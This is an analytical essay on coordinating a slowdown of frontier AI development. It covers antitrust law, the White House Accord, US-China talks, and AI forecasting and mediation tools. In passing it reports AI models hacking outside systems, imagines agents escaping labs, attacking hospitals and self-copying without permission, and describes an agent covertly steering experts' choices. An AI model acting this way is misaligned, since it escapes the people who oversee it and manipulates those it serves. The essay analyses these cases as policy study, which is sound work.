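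These messages are not binding, and they leave out the details that any deal would have to settle. "Slow" could mean a cap on the growth of computing power, a longer wait between training a model and releasing it, or a limit on how much research AI may do without people. A lab that trains continuously but releases one model a year would comply with the second rule and might break the other two. Berkowitz pointed out that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what slowing down or oversight meant.

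Fearon's problem of private information applies here too. An executive who wants a slower race would post the same message as one who only wants to look responsible before Congress acts. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown would be exposed as a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election ploy. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative than messages. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which could count as such an action. However, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) noted reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may have cost it less than it seems.

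Rivals abroad limit how much any of these companies would slow down. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than the lead American companies have over Chinese ones, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Because of the same constraint, labs in Gan's model could delay by only 12 months, and most of the danger remained. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China.

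### How competition law bears on a deal

Companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. For most others, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefit to it.

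Safety is an awkward defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that a defendant can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

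Agreements about technology can also break the law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Those carmakers were holding back a protective technology. A pacing agreement would have the opposite purpose, but it would also be a promise between competitors to develop something more slowly than they could.

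Labs' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. Any lab can slow down or admit evaluators on its own. Labs can also campaign together for a new law, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government. Shared safety tests are usually defensible if every company can use them. The risk is higher if labs exchange confidential plans for future models, and highest if they jointly limit how fast anyone trains or releases them. Unfortunately, a deal may most need a limit on speed, since the labs in Gan's model responded to a higher safety tax by expanding their research.

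*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, describes four ways for labs to stop work when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and pause. The paper names antitrust law as an obstacle to any such scheme. The second and third look the most exposed to it because competitors promise each other to stop work, which the fourth doesn't require.

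Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". Antitrust law doesn't explain why a lab fails to raise its own safety spending, but it does help explain why labs can't exchange promises about speed, which no lab can do alone. An exemption that covered only specified safety measures, expired after a few years and required a government official to attend every meeting would give the companies little cover for fixing prices or dividing up customers.

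### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members who receive reports from the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

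A board committee that hears directly from the safety team and the auditor could act on a warning even if executives dismissed it. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. It also had no dates at first. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a government task force had adopted its charter in October. The task force agreed some dates with the companies in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.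 By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord makes some progress on verification, since outsiders will examine controls that only employees could see before. But none of its four layers sets a safety tax or a limit on speed, so the auditors will check whether each company's controls work, not whether its rivals can slow down without falling behind. Companies could also meet the January deadline with weak standards. And the government may not want to go further. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. According to the text, laws might eventually make sense, but Trump has resisted new safety rules.

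### The dialogue between the United States and China

Talks between the two governments began with a narrower aim. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" instead of AI.

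A warning channel could help keep a government from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American hospitals, officials in Washington might blame the Chinese state. A quick message from Beijing could give them a reason to wait. But the channel would work only if Beijing were willing to send that message, and admitting an accident is embarrassing and may reveal what a country's models can do.

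Neither government has said publicly when it would have to send an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups it set up.

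In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said a day later that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which was the clearest new commitment (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,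 Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase is too vague to check.

These statements of intent commit the two governments to talking and to warning each other, but they don't limit how fast either side develops AI. Several obstacles stand in the way of a stronger agreement. The most difficult is Fearon's commitment problem, because each side would have to trust the other with an advantage that it might later use. The dispute over chips illustrates this. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, likewise found the dispute over export controls unresolved. While China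 is behind and short of chips, a promise to slow down could leave it permanently behind. Americans who support the controls worry that a slowdown would instead let China catch up and then abandon the deal.

Amodei wants the United States both to coordinate with China and to keep its export controls. These aims partly conflict. A longer lead gives American labs more time to slow down before Chinese labs overtake them, so they can accept a higher safety tax without an agreement. But the controls that lengthen the lead also give Beijing less reason to believe that an agreement would treat it fairly.

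### Amodei's second essay

By November, Amodei had moved from voluntary steps to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building the next generation of AI), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

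No other company or government has agreed to any of this essay's proposals, which will bind nobody unless Congress passes them. Still, a law would deal with more obstacles than the earlier efforts did. Labs wouldn't need to make a deal with each other, which avoids most of the antitrust problem. They also couldn't withdraw when business gets difficult, and evaluators would enter all of them at once. But the law wouldn't apply to developers in China, and someone would have to define "full recursive self-improvement" as a limit that a court could apply, perhaps a maximum share of research that AI may carry out without human review.

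Amodei also relies on a form of influence that needs no agreement, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new hires who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could raise the feasible tax a little, because safety spending would help a lab recruit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race, and considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

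### Whether companies should set the pace

Karpf also objects more broadly that these plans leave the industry to regulate itself. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made them. He also argues that the company could revise its commitments whenever they became inconvenient. A rule that every lab must adopt the audits Anthropic already carries out would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. Karpf would prefer that regulators use the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

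Some companies say that, at least in principle, the public should decide the pace of AI. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that this decision should be made through democratic processes, not by any single lab, company or interest group. A company can hold that view sincerely, or use it as a reason to do nothing until a law passes.

The reply to Karpf is that voluntary steps and legislation can go together. In his first essay, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators. In passages of the second that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. Those positions would be odd for a company that only wanted protection from regulators. Because the president tells AI firms to police themselves, refusing voluntary measures in 2026 would probably have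 meant having no measures at all.

Karpf is nevertheless right that voluntary measures give other labs no guarantee. If a lab can dismiss its evaluators, its rivals can't safely base their own spending on what those evaluators report. The measures are still worth taking for the experience they provide and the incidents they may uncover.

### Which obstacles AI tools could move

No account of these events describes anyone using AI to negotiate terms or check compliance. Staff probably used chatbots for drafting and translation, but the July statement was a petition, the companies will hire auditors, and officials set up the incident channel in meetings. The events of 2026 are therefore a baseline for coordination with little or no help from AI tools, and they can't confirm or refute Cotton-Barratt's claim. AI did affect coordination in another way, since Amodei gave an attack by AI agents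 as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

Coordination tools are most clearly useful when the parties already want a deal but haven't settled its terms. For example, two governments trying to define an incident could have an AI system write several hundred hypothetical cases. Each government could privately mark the cases it would report, and the system could reveal only those that both had marked. AI tools also show promise for problems of private information and verification, because an AI auditor might inspect confidential data without passing it on to a rival. Better forecasts and experiments could reduce disagreement about the risk, though less among people who profit from doubting it.

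Commitment problems are harder for AI to solve. Tools that detect violations sooner would make cheating less rewarding, but they can't stop a future president from leaving an agreement. AI could help lawyers draft an antitrust exemption, but only Congress can grant one. AI could also create new antitrust problems. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. A court might see a similar problem in a system that collected several labs' development plans and recommended a pace to each.

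Tools can do least about a lack of political will, but people can mistake other obstacles for it. A useful test is whether a party would sign an agreement if checking the other side's compliance were free and perfect. Amodei's stated reason for limiting a slowdown is that Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would pull ahead, so reliable verification of a Chinese slowdown should let him accept a longer one. According to the report of Bessent's speech, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Better verification could change his answer if he meant that he feared China would cheat, but not if he meant that the United States should stay ahead whatever China does.

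## Using AI to build a shared view of the risk

Negotiators can only reach a deal that both sides prefer to no deal. If one side thinks the danger from AI is negligible, it will see a slowdown as a sacrifice with no benefit, however good the terms. The two sides can still reach a deal if they disagree somewhat about the risk, and a made-up example shows roughly how much they can disagree.

### A deal between governments at 1% and 10%

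Suppose two governments are considering a joint one-year slowdown. Each values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $10 trillion and believes the slowdown would halve the chance of one. The doubtful government puts that chance at 1%, so it thinks the slowdown would remove half a percentage point of risk, which is worth $50 billion. The worried government puts it at 10%, so it thinks the slowdown would remove five points, worth $500 billion. Each government would reject a slowdown that cost it more than its own estimate of the benefit.

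| Cost of the slowdown to each government | Doubtful government (1%) | Worried government (10%) | Payment from the worried government that would save the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Accepts | Accepts | None needed |
| $100 billion | Refuses | Accepts | $50–400 billion |
| $200 billion | Refuses | Accepts | $150–300 billion |
| $300 billion | Refuses | Accepts | No payment works |
| $600 billion | Refuses | Refuses | No payment works |

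Good negotiators could save the deal by having the worried government pay the doubtful one, as long as the slowdown costs each side less than $275 billion. Above that, the total cost exceeds the $550 billion the two governments together think the slowdown is worth, so no payment could make the deal worthwhile for both. Payments would be awkward even below that level, because the doubtful government could spend the money on its own AI programme and would have a reason to keep expressing doubt after it had privately begun to worry.

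It may be better to raise the doubtful government's estimate, which needs to reach only 4%, not 10%, at a cost of $200 billion. Suppose both governments learn of an incident that is slightly more than four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the doubtful government should move from 1% to 4%, and the worried one from 10% to about 31%. Their estimates would then be further apart in percentage points, but both governments would accept the slowdown.

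Agreement about the risk can also prevent a deal. If the governments settled on 5.5%, the simple average of their estimates, both would pay $200 billion. If they instead took the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, they would settle on about 3.2% and neither would pay. Honest tools could therefore raise or lower the feasible safety tax.

The governments also have to agree on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. A government that accepted the 10% figure but thought slowing down would only lower the risk to 9% would pay no more than $100 billion for the slowdown.

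### What AI tools could add

Discussion alone may not bring people much closer to a shared view of the risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved far towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

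AI could make this kind of work much cheaper. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which experts break a large question into a network of smaller ones, chosen for how much the experts would learn about the large question from each answer. It applied the method to the debate over AI risk. An AI system could draft thousands of such questions for two governments and look for the few on which their predictions differ most. One such question might be whether, by the end of 2027, outside evaluators will report that an AI agent copied itself to another company's servers without permission. Each government could write down in advance how either answer would change its estimate of the risk.

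Questions like this have to be precise enough to score. Carlsmith singles out forecasting as a use of AI labour because outcomes provide concrete, numerical feedback for training a system and judging its work. *AI tools for existential security* suggests that trusted AI systems with strong general track records could align the expectations of different parties. For that to work, someone has to publish the forecasts before the outcomes are known and keep the bad ones on the record, because a developer that showed only its successes could make almost any system look good.

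Fact-checking would help most after an incident. If AI agents attacked a hospital network, the two governments might dispute whether anyone had told the agents to do it. An AI system could compare each side's account with the server logs and list the claims the logs support or contradict. It would need the original records, which a government may not want to share. It would also need a known error rate on claims people have already settled, measured separately for claims that favour each side, because a system that is 95% accurate overall could still make most of its mistakes in one country's favour.

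Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust an AI system built by the other's companies. Each government could run its own system on the same evidence, and the two could then compare answers. Agreement between an American and a Chinese model would be harder for either government to dismiss, though models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. A simple test of neutrality is to swap the names of the two countries in a question and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

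### How good AI forecasters have become

The best public evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. People and AI systems compete in its seasonal Metaculus Cup, with new topical questions released each week (Metaculus, 2026). According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a season has about fifty questions, such as who will win the elections in Nepal. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a system from the company Preseen came third. An AI system then won the Cup for the first time in the summer season (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

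*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August the leading bot had 661 points and the best human 621, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Although de Neufville works with Preseen, he compared these results to exhibition matches and did not think they proved that AI was equal to people.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio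 by 100. A score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores below. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 50%.

| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
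| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Choosing the right bots also mattered. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a government that averaged every available model would get much worse forecasts than one that tracked which models did well.

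A third comparison gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their current performance. It planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

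Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, writes that AI has not equalled them in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus as finding that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in either 2026 round. The company's objection that these forecasting contests use short-term questions is stronger.

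### Why the skill may not carry over to catastrophe

Forecasting questions that resolve within months usually have precedents. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can ground nearly every part of a forecast in historical rates and detailed analysis, and can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One bot read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. But AI has never taken control from humanity, so there is no historical rate for it, and forecasters have to rely on contested arguments. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

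Rare events also produce too little feedback to settle an argument before a catastrophe happens. If the 1% and 10% in the example were annual risks, a year without a catastrophe would be only 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. It would take 32 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be wrong where errors matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

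AI progress may be one of the areas that are hard to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. As one failure, he cites their forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single miss at 5% proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. Some experts Alexander spoke to didn't think there was a problem. If there is one, a forecaster that both governments trust could make them complacent.

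Deciding whether to slow down also requires conditional forecasts, which estimate the risk if labs slow down and the risk if they don't. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

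Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead. Labs might slow down only after alarming incidents, so catastrophe could be more likely in futures where they slow down than in futures where they don't, even if slowing down always reduces the risk. Governments need to know how the slowdown itself affects the risk. Researchers at the institute are studying this kind of question with Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. In the game, unlike in the real world, they can go back to a saved point, change one decision and play out the result many times.

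### Whether AI changes people's minds

An accurate forecast doesn't help a negotiation if nobody believes it, but AI can change at least some beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talk with a chatbot about either that theory or, as a control, an unrelated topic. Three rounds of discussion about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true. However, the evidence against those theories was already strong, while there is no settled answer about the chance of an AI catastrophe for a chatbot to present.

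AI advice can also influence experts' judgment. In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 50 analysts used its coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the analysts had to choose between reasonable alternatives, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts.

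*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that analysts followed an AI agent's preference 86% of the time across four decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who already had a view were 53 percentage points more likely to change it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. More experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. About half later considered the final recommendation more their own idea than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the AI when they explained their choices.

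The agent was still useful. Serious flaws appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Two governments that used the same system might therefore make fewer mistakes and agree more often, but part of their agreement could come from an arbitrary preference in the system that neither had noticed. The researchers warned about this false consensus and suggested that an agent should present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Someone could also use the same influence to manipulate officials deliberately.

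Separate AI assistants might instead keep the two sides' views of the risk apart. Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans talked to an AI interviewer about Donald Trump's economic policies and then predicted his approval ratings. Some could consult an assistant that remembered the interview, others could use one that did not, and the rest had no assistant. The comparison is relevant to diplomacy because an official's assistant will probably remember years of the official's opinions.

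None of these experiments involved officials, and none tested whether giving two opposed groups the same forecast brought their views closer together. The results make it plausible that AI could narrow a disagreement between governments, but the participants had far less to lose by changing their minds than officials would.

### When the quarrel is over interests

States may disagree less about the danger than about who should give up an advantage. Suppose both governments in the example put the risk at 10%, so each values the slowdown at $500 billion. If slowing down costs the leading country $200 billion directly and another $400 billion in lost advantage, that country will refuse, even though the two agree about the risk. Interests can also shape beliefs, because a government that wants to race has a motive to look for flaws in any forecast that supports slowing down.

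The best reply is that public acceptance of the danger changes which policies leaders can defend at home. A president who privately believes the 10% figure may still refuse to slow down if opponents would call it surrender. That attack is harder to make if the opponents endorsed the forecasters before seeing the result. It is harder still if the rival government has published the same estimate, because the slowdown then looks less like a trick by one side. For this to work, the estimate has to be common knowledge, so a confidential briefing isn't enough, however accurate it is.

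Something like this happened with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the 1970s, the American manufacturer DuPont publicly promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. In early 1988, three senators asked DuPont to keep that promise, and it refused. In mid-March, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would phase the chemicals out. The earlier promise and a respected assessment had made refusal hard to defend. But DuPont was also developing substitutes, and a lab that slows down has no comparable product to sell instead.

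A public forecast that AI will soon do most scientific research makes losing control of AI seem more likely, but it also makes winning the race seem more valuable. Forecasts about ozone had no such side effect. In the example, raising the leading country's estimate of the risk from 1% to 10% increases what it would pay for a slowdown by $450 billion. If the same forecast also raised the country's estimate of its lead's value by $500 billion, it would be less willing to slow down than before.

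## Using AI to find and negotiate agreements

Two labs or governments that both want to slow AI development still have to agree on how often inspectors may visit, how long to hold a new model before release and how fast anyone may add computing power. Each side has a reason to hide which of these terms matters most to it, because the other could demand more in return for it. If both sides shared their priorities with an AI system in confidence, it might find terms that neither would have risked suggesting.

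### How an AI-assisted negotiation would run

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a procedure in which each party has an AI delegate that works only for that party. The delegate reads the relevant documents, then asks the person or organisation it represents about whatever remains unclear. A lab's delegate might ask whether the lab would accept two more inspections a year in return for releasing its models a month sooner. That is more useful than asking how important inspections are, since people tend to call everything important. The lab's safety and sales staff would give different answers, so someone has to decide beforehand whose answers count.

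The delegates then negotiate through another AI system, a neutral mediator that can receive private information from each side without passing it to the other. A trusted third party could run the mediator. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests a cryptographically secure system with transparent code. The mediator searches for deals that both sides should like and sends them to the delegates. Each delegate brings its human principal a proposal and explains what their side would have to give up to get more. It also asks the principal about anything important that it can't judge. The principals accept or refuse the deal, and making them keep to it is a separate problem.

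Forethought considers parts of this impossible today, because nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need, and developers don't know how to make an AI delegate reliably serve the real interests of the person or group it represents, rather than flatter them. Forethought recommends practising on small disputes, such as office temperature.

### Trading one issue for another

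A mediator is most useful when the parties disagree about several things. Suppose two labs can legally negotiate over three issues. Each lab divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it cares about each one. A lab scores all of an issue's points if it gets the outcome it wants, and half if the labs settle on the midpoint.

| Issue | Lab A wants | Lab B wants | Points for Lab A | Points for Lab B |
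|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits per year | 12 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Months between training and release | 2 | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| Limit on yearly growth in training compute | 50% | 150% | 20 | 20 |

Lab A suspects Lab B cuts corners, so it cares most about inspections. Lab B thinks both labs release models before testing them properly, so it cares most about the wait before release.

If the labs split every difference, they get seven visits, a four-month wait and a 100% limit, which is worth 50 points to each. If each lab instead gives way on the issue that matters less to it, and they split the difference only on the third, they get 12 visits, a six-month wait and the same 100% limit, which is worth 70 points to each. If each lab values having no agreement at 55 points, they will reject the split but accept the trade. Someone who saw only the split fail might conclude that the labs didn't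 want a deal.

Two competent negotiators could find this trade without a computer. But with 20 issues and five options for each, there are about 95 trillion possible packages. Software can search that many, but only if it has information on how much each side cares about each issue, which negotiators conceal.

The trade in this example also makes the agreement stricter, but only by chance. If Lab A cared most about short waits and Lab B about keeping inspectors out, the best trade would be two visits a year and a two-month wait. Both labs would again get 70 points, and the public would get very little. A mediator that serves only the labs has no reason to prefer the stricter deal, so a government that wants a higher safety tax would have to set minimum terms before the search begins.

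### Why a party might lie to the mediator

Suppose the mediator divides the gains from a deal equally, measuring each lab's gain from what it claims it would get without one. If both labs truthfully say 55, each gets 70. If Lab A says 75 instead, the mediator also gives Lab A the terms it wants on compute growth, so Lab A gets 80 and Lab B gets 60. If both say 75, no package satisfies them and both are left with 55. So each lab is tempted to exaggerate, hoping the other won't.

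In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a deal is worth to them. The ranges of possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Under these conditions, no procedure can close every worthwhile deal without outside money while also giving both sides a reason to be honest and ensuring that neither expects to lose by taking part.

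Suppose one government would pay another to slow down. The slowdown is worth $60 billion to the first and costs the second $40 billion. A mediator can get both to report these figures honestly by charging the first government the cost the second reports and paying the second the benefit the first reports. Neither can then get a better price by misreporting its own figure. But the first pays $40 billion and the second receives $60 billion, so the mediator has to cover the $20 billion difference. Entry fees could cover it instead, but they would drive some governments away. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other scheme avoids this problem.

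A mediator with no money of its own can still get honest answers if it turns down some worthwhile deals. Suppose the benefit and the cost could each be anything from zero to $100 billion, with every figure equally likely. The best such mediator arranges a slowdown only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least $25 billion. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only 16% of the possible gains. That would be a good result for trade, but it is less reassuring for AI safety, because a slowdown that barely benefits the two governments could greatly benefit everyone else.

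There are also possible ways around the theorem. If both governments knew that the benefit was at least $60 billion and the cost at most $40 billion, both would gain from a deal with a fixed payment of $50 billion, and neither would need to reveal anything. Better forecasts could narrow the ranges in this way. An ally or a foundation could supply the missing money. The theorem also assumes that the mediator can only ask questions, but an AI system with access to a lab's accounts could check some of the answers. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by lying, and aims for a system in which they rarely do, or can't easily tell when they would.

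### Bringing in the mediator after a deal

Honesty is less risky once the parties have signed an agreement. A buyer who urgently needs a web address will hide her deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. After they agree on a price, she can mention the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. If the original deal stands unless both sides accept a replacement, neither can use the new information to undo its earlier concessions.

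Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this idea with 344 Americans, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. Some pairs kept whatever deal they reached. For the others, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal. Participants adopted the proposal 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms, which people's own agreements almost never contained. Participants who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale.

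Earlier software did much worse. Yang and Nyarko describe a system that used preferences people had entered before negotiating. With it, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient first deal improved that deal. The language model collected people's current preferences after the first deal and wrote the new terms itself.

The participants were strangers who would not bargain with each other again, and they earned bonuses for good deals rather than for beating the other side. Labs and governments negotiate repeatedly, so a weakness that one side can safely admit after this year's agreement could be used against it in next year's talks. The method also needs an initial deal to improve. The United States and China have one, the AI incident channel they announced in September. A mediator could privately ask each government what it would like to add, and the existing arrangement would stay in place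 if they rejected the resulting proposal.

### Mediators that draft common positions

The best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, helps people find shared opinions rather than negotiate bargains. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in Britain. In groups of about five, people privately wrote their views on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked these and criticised the top one, and the system revised it.

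The researchers compared the machine with a human mediator in 75 groups. The mediator was a participant whom they had trained and offered a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In the main experiments, the gap between the percentages for and against a proposal grew by about eight points on average, as if a group had moved from 60–40 to 64–36. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. When a representative sample of 200 people used the system, their views moved closer together on several issues but not on Brexit.

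These results are from 2024 and used a model that was small even then, so newer systems can probably draft better statements. More importantly, unlike rival labs in talks, the participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. The researchers also assumed good faith. Their system gives some protection against exaggeration because it counts rankings, so a member who exaggerates his dislike of a statement can still only rank it last. But the trade between Lab A and Lab B depended on knowing how strongly each lab felt about each issue, so a mediator that looks for such trades loses that protection.

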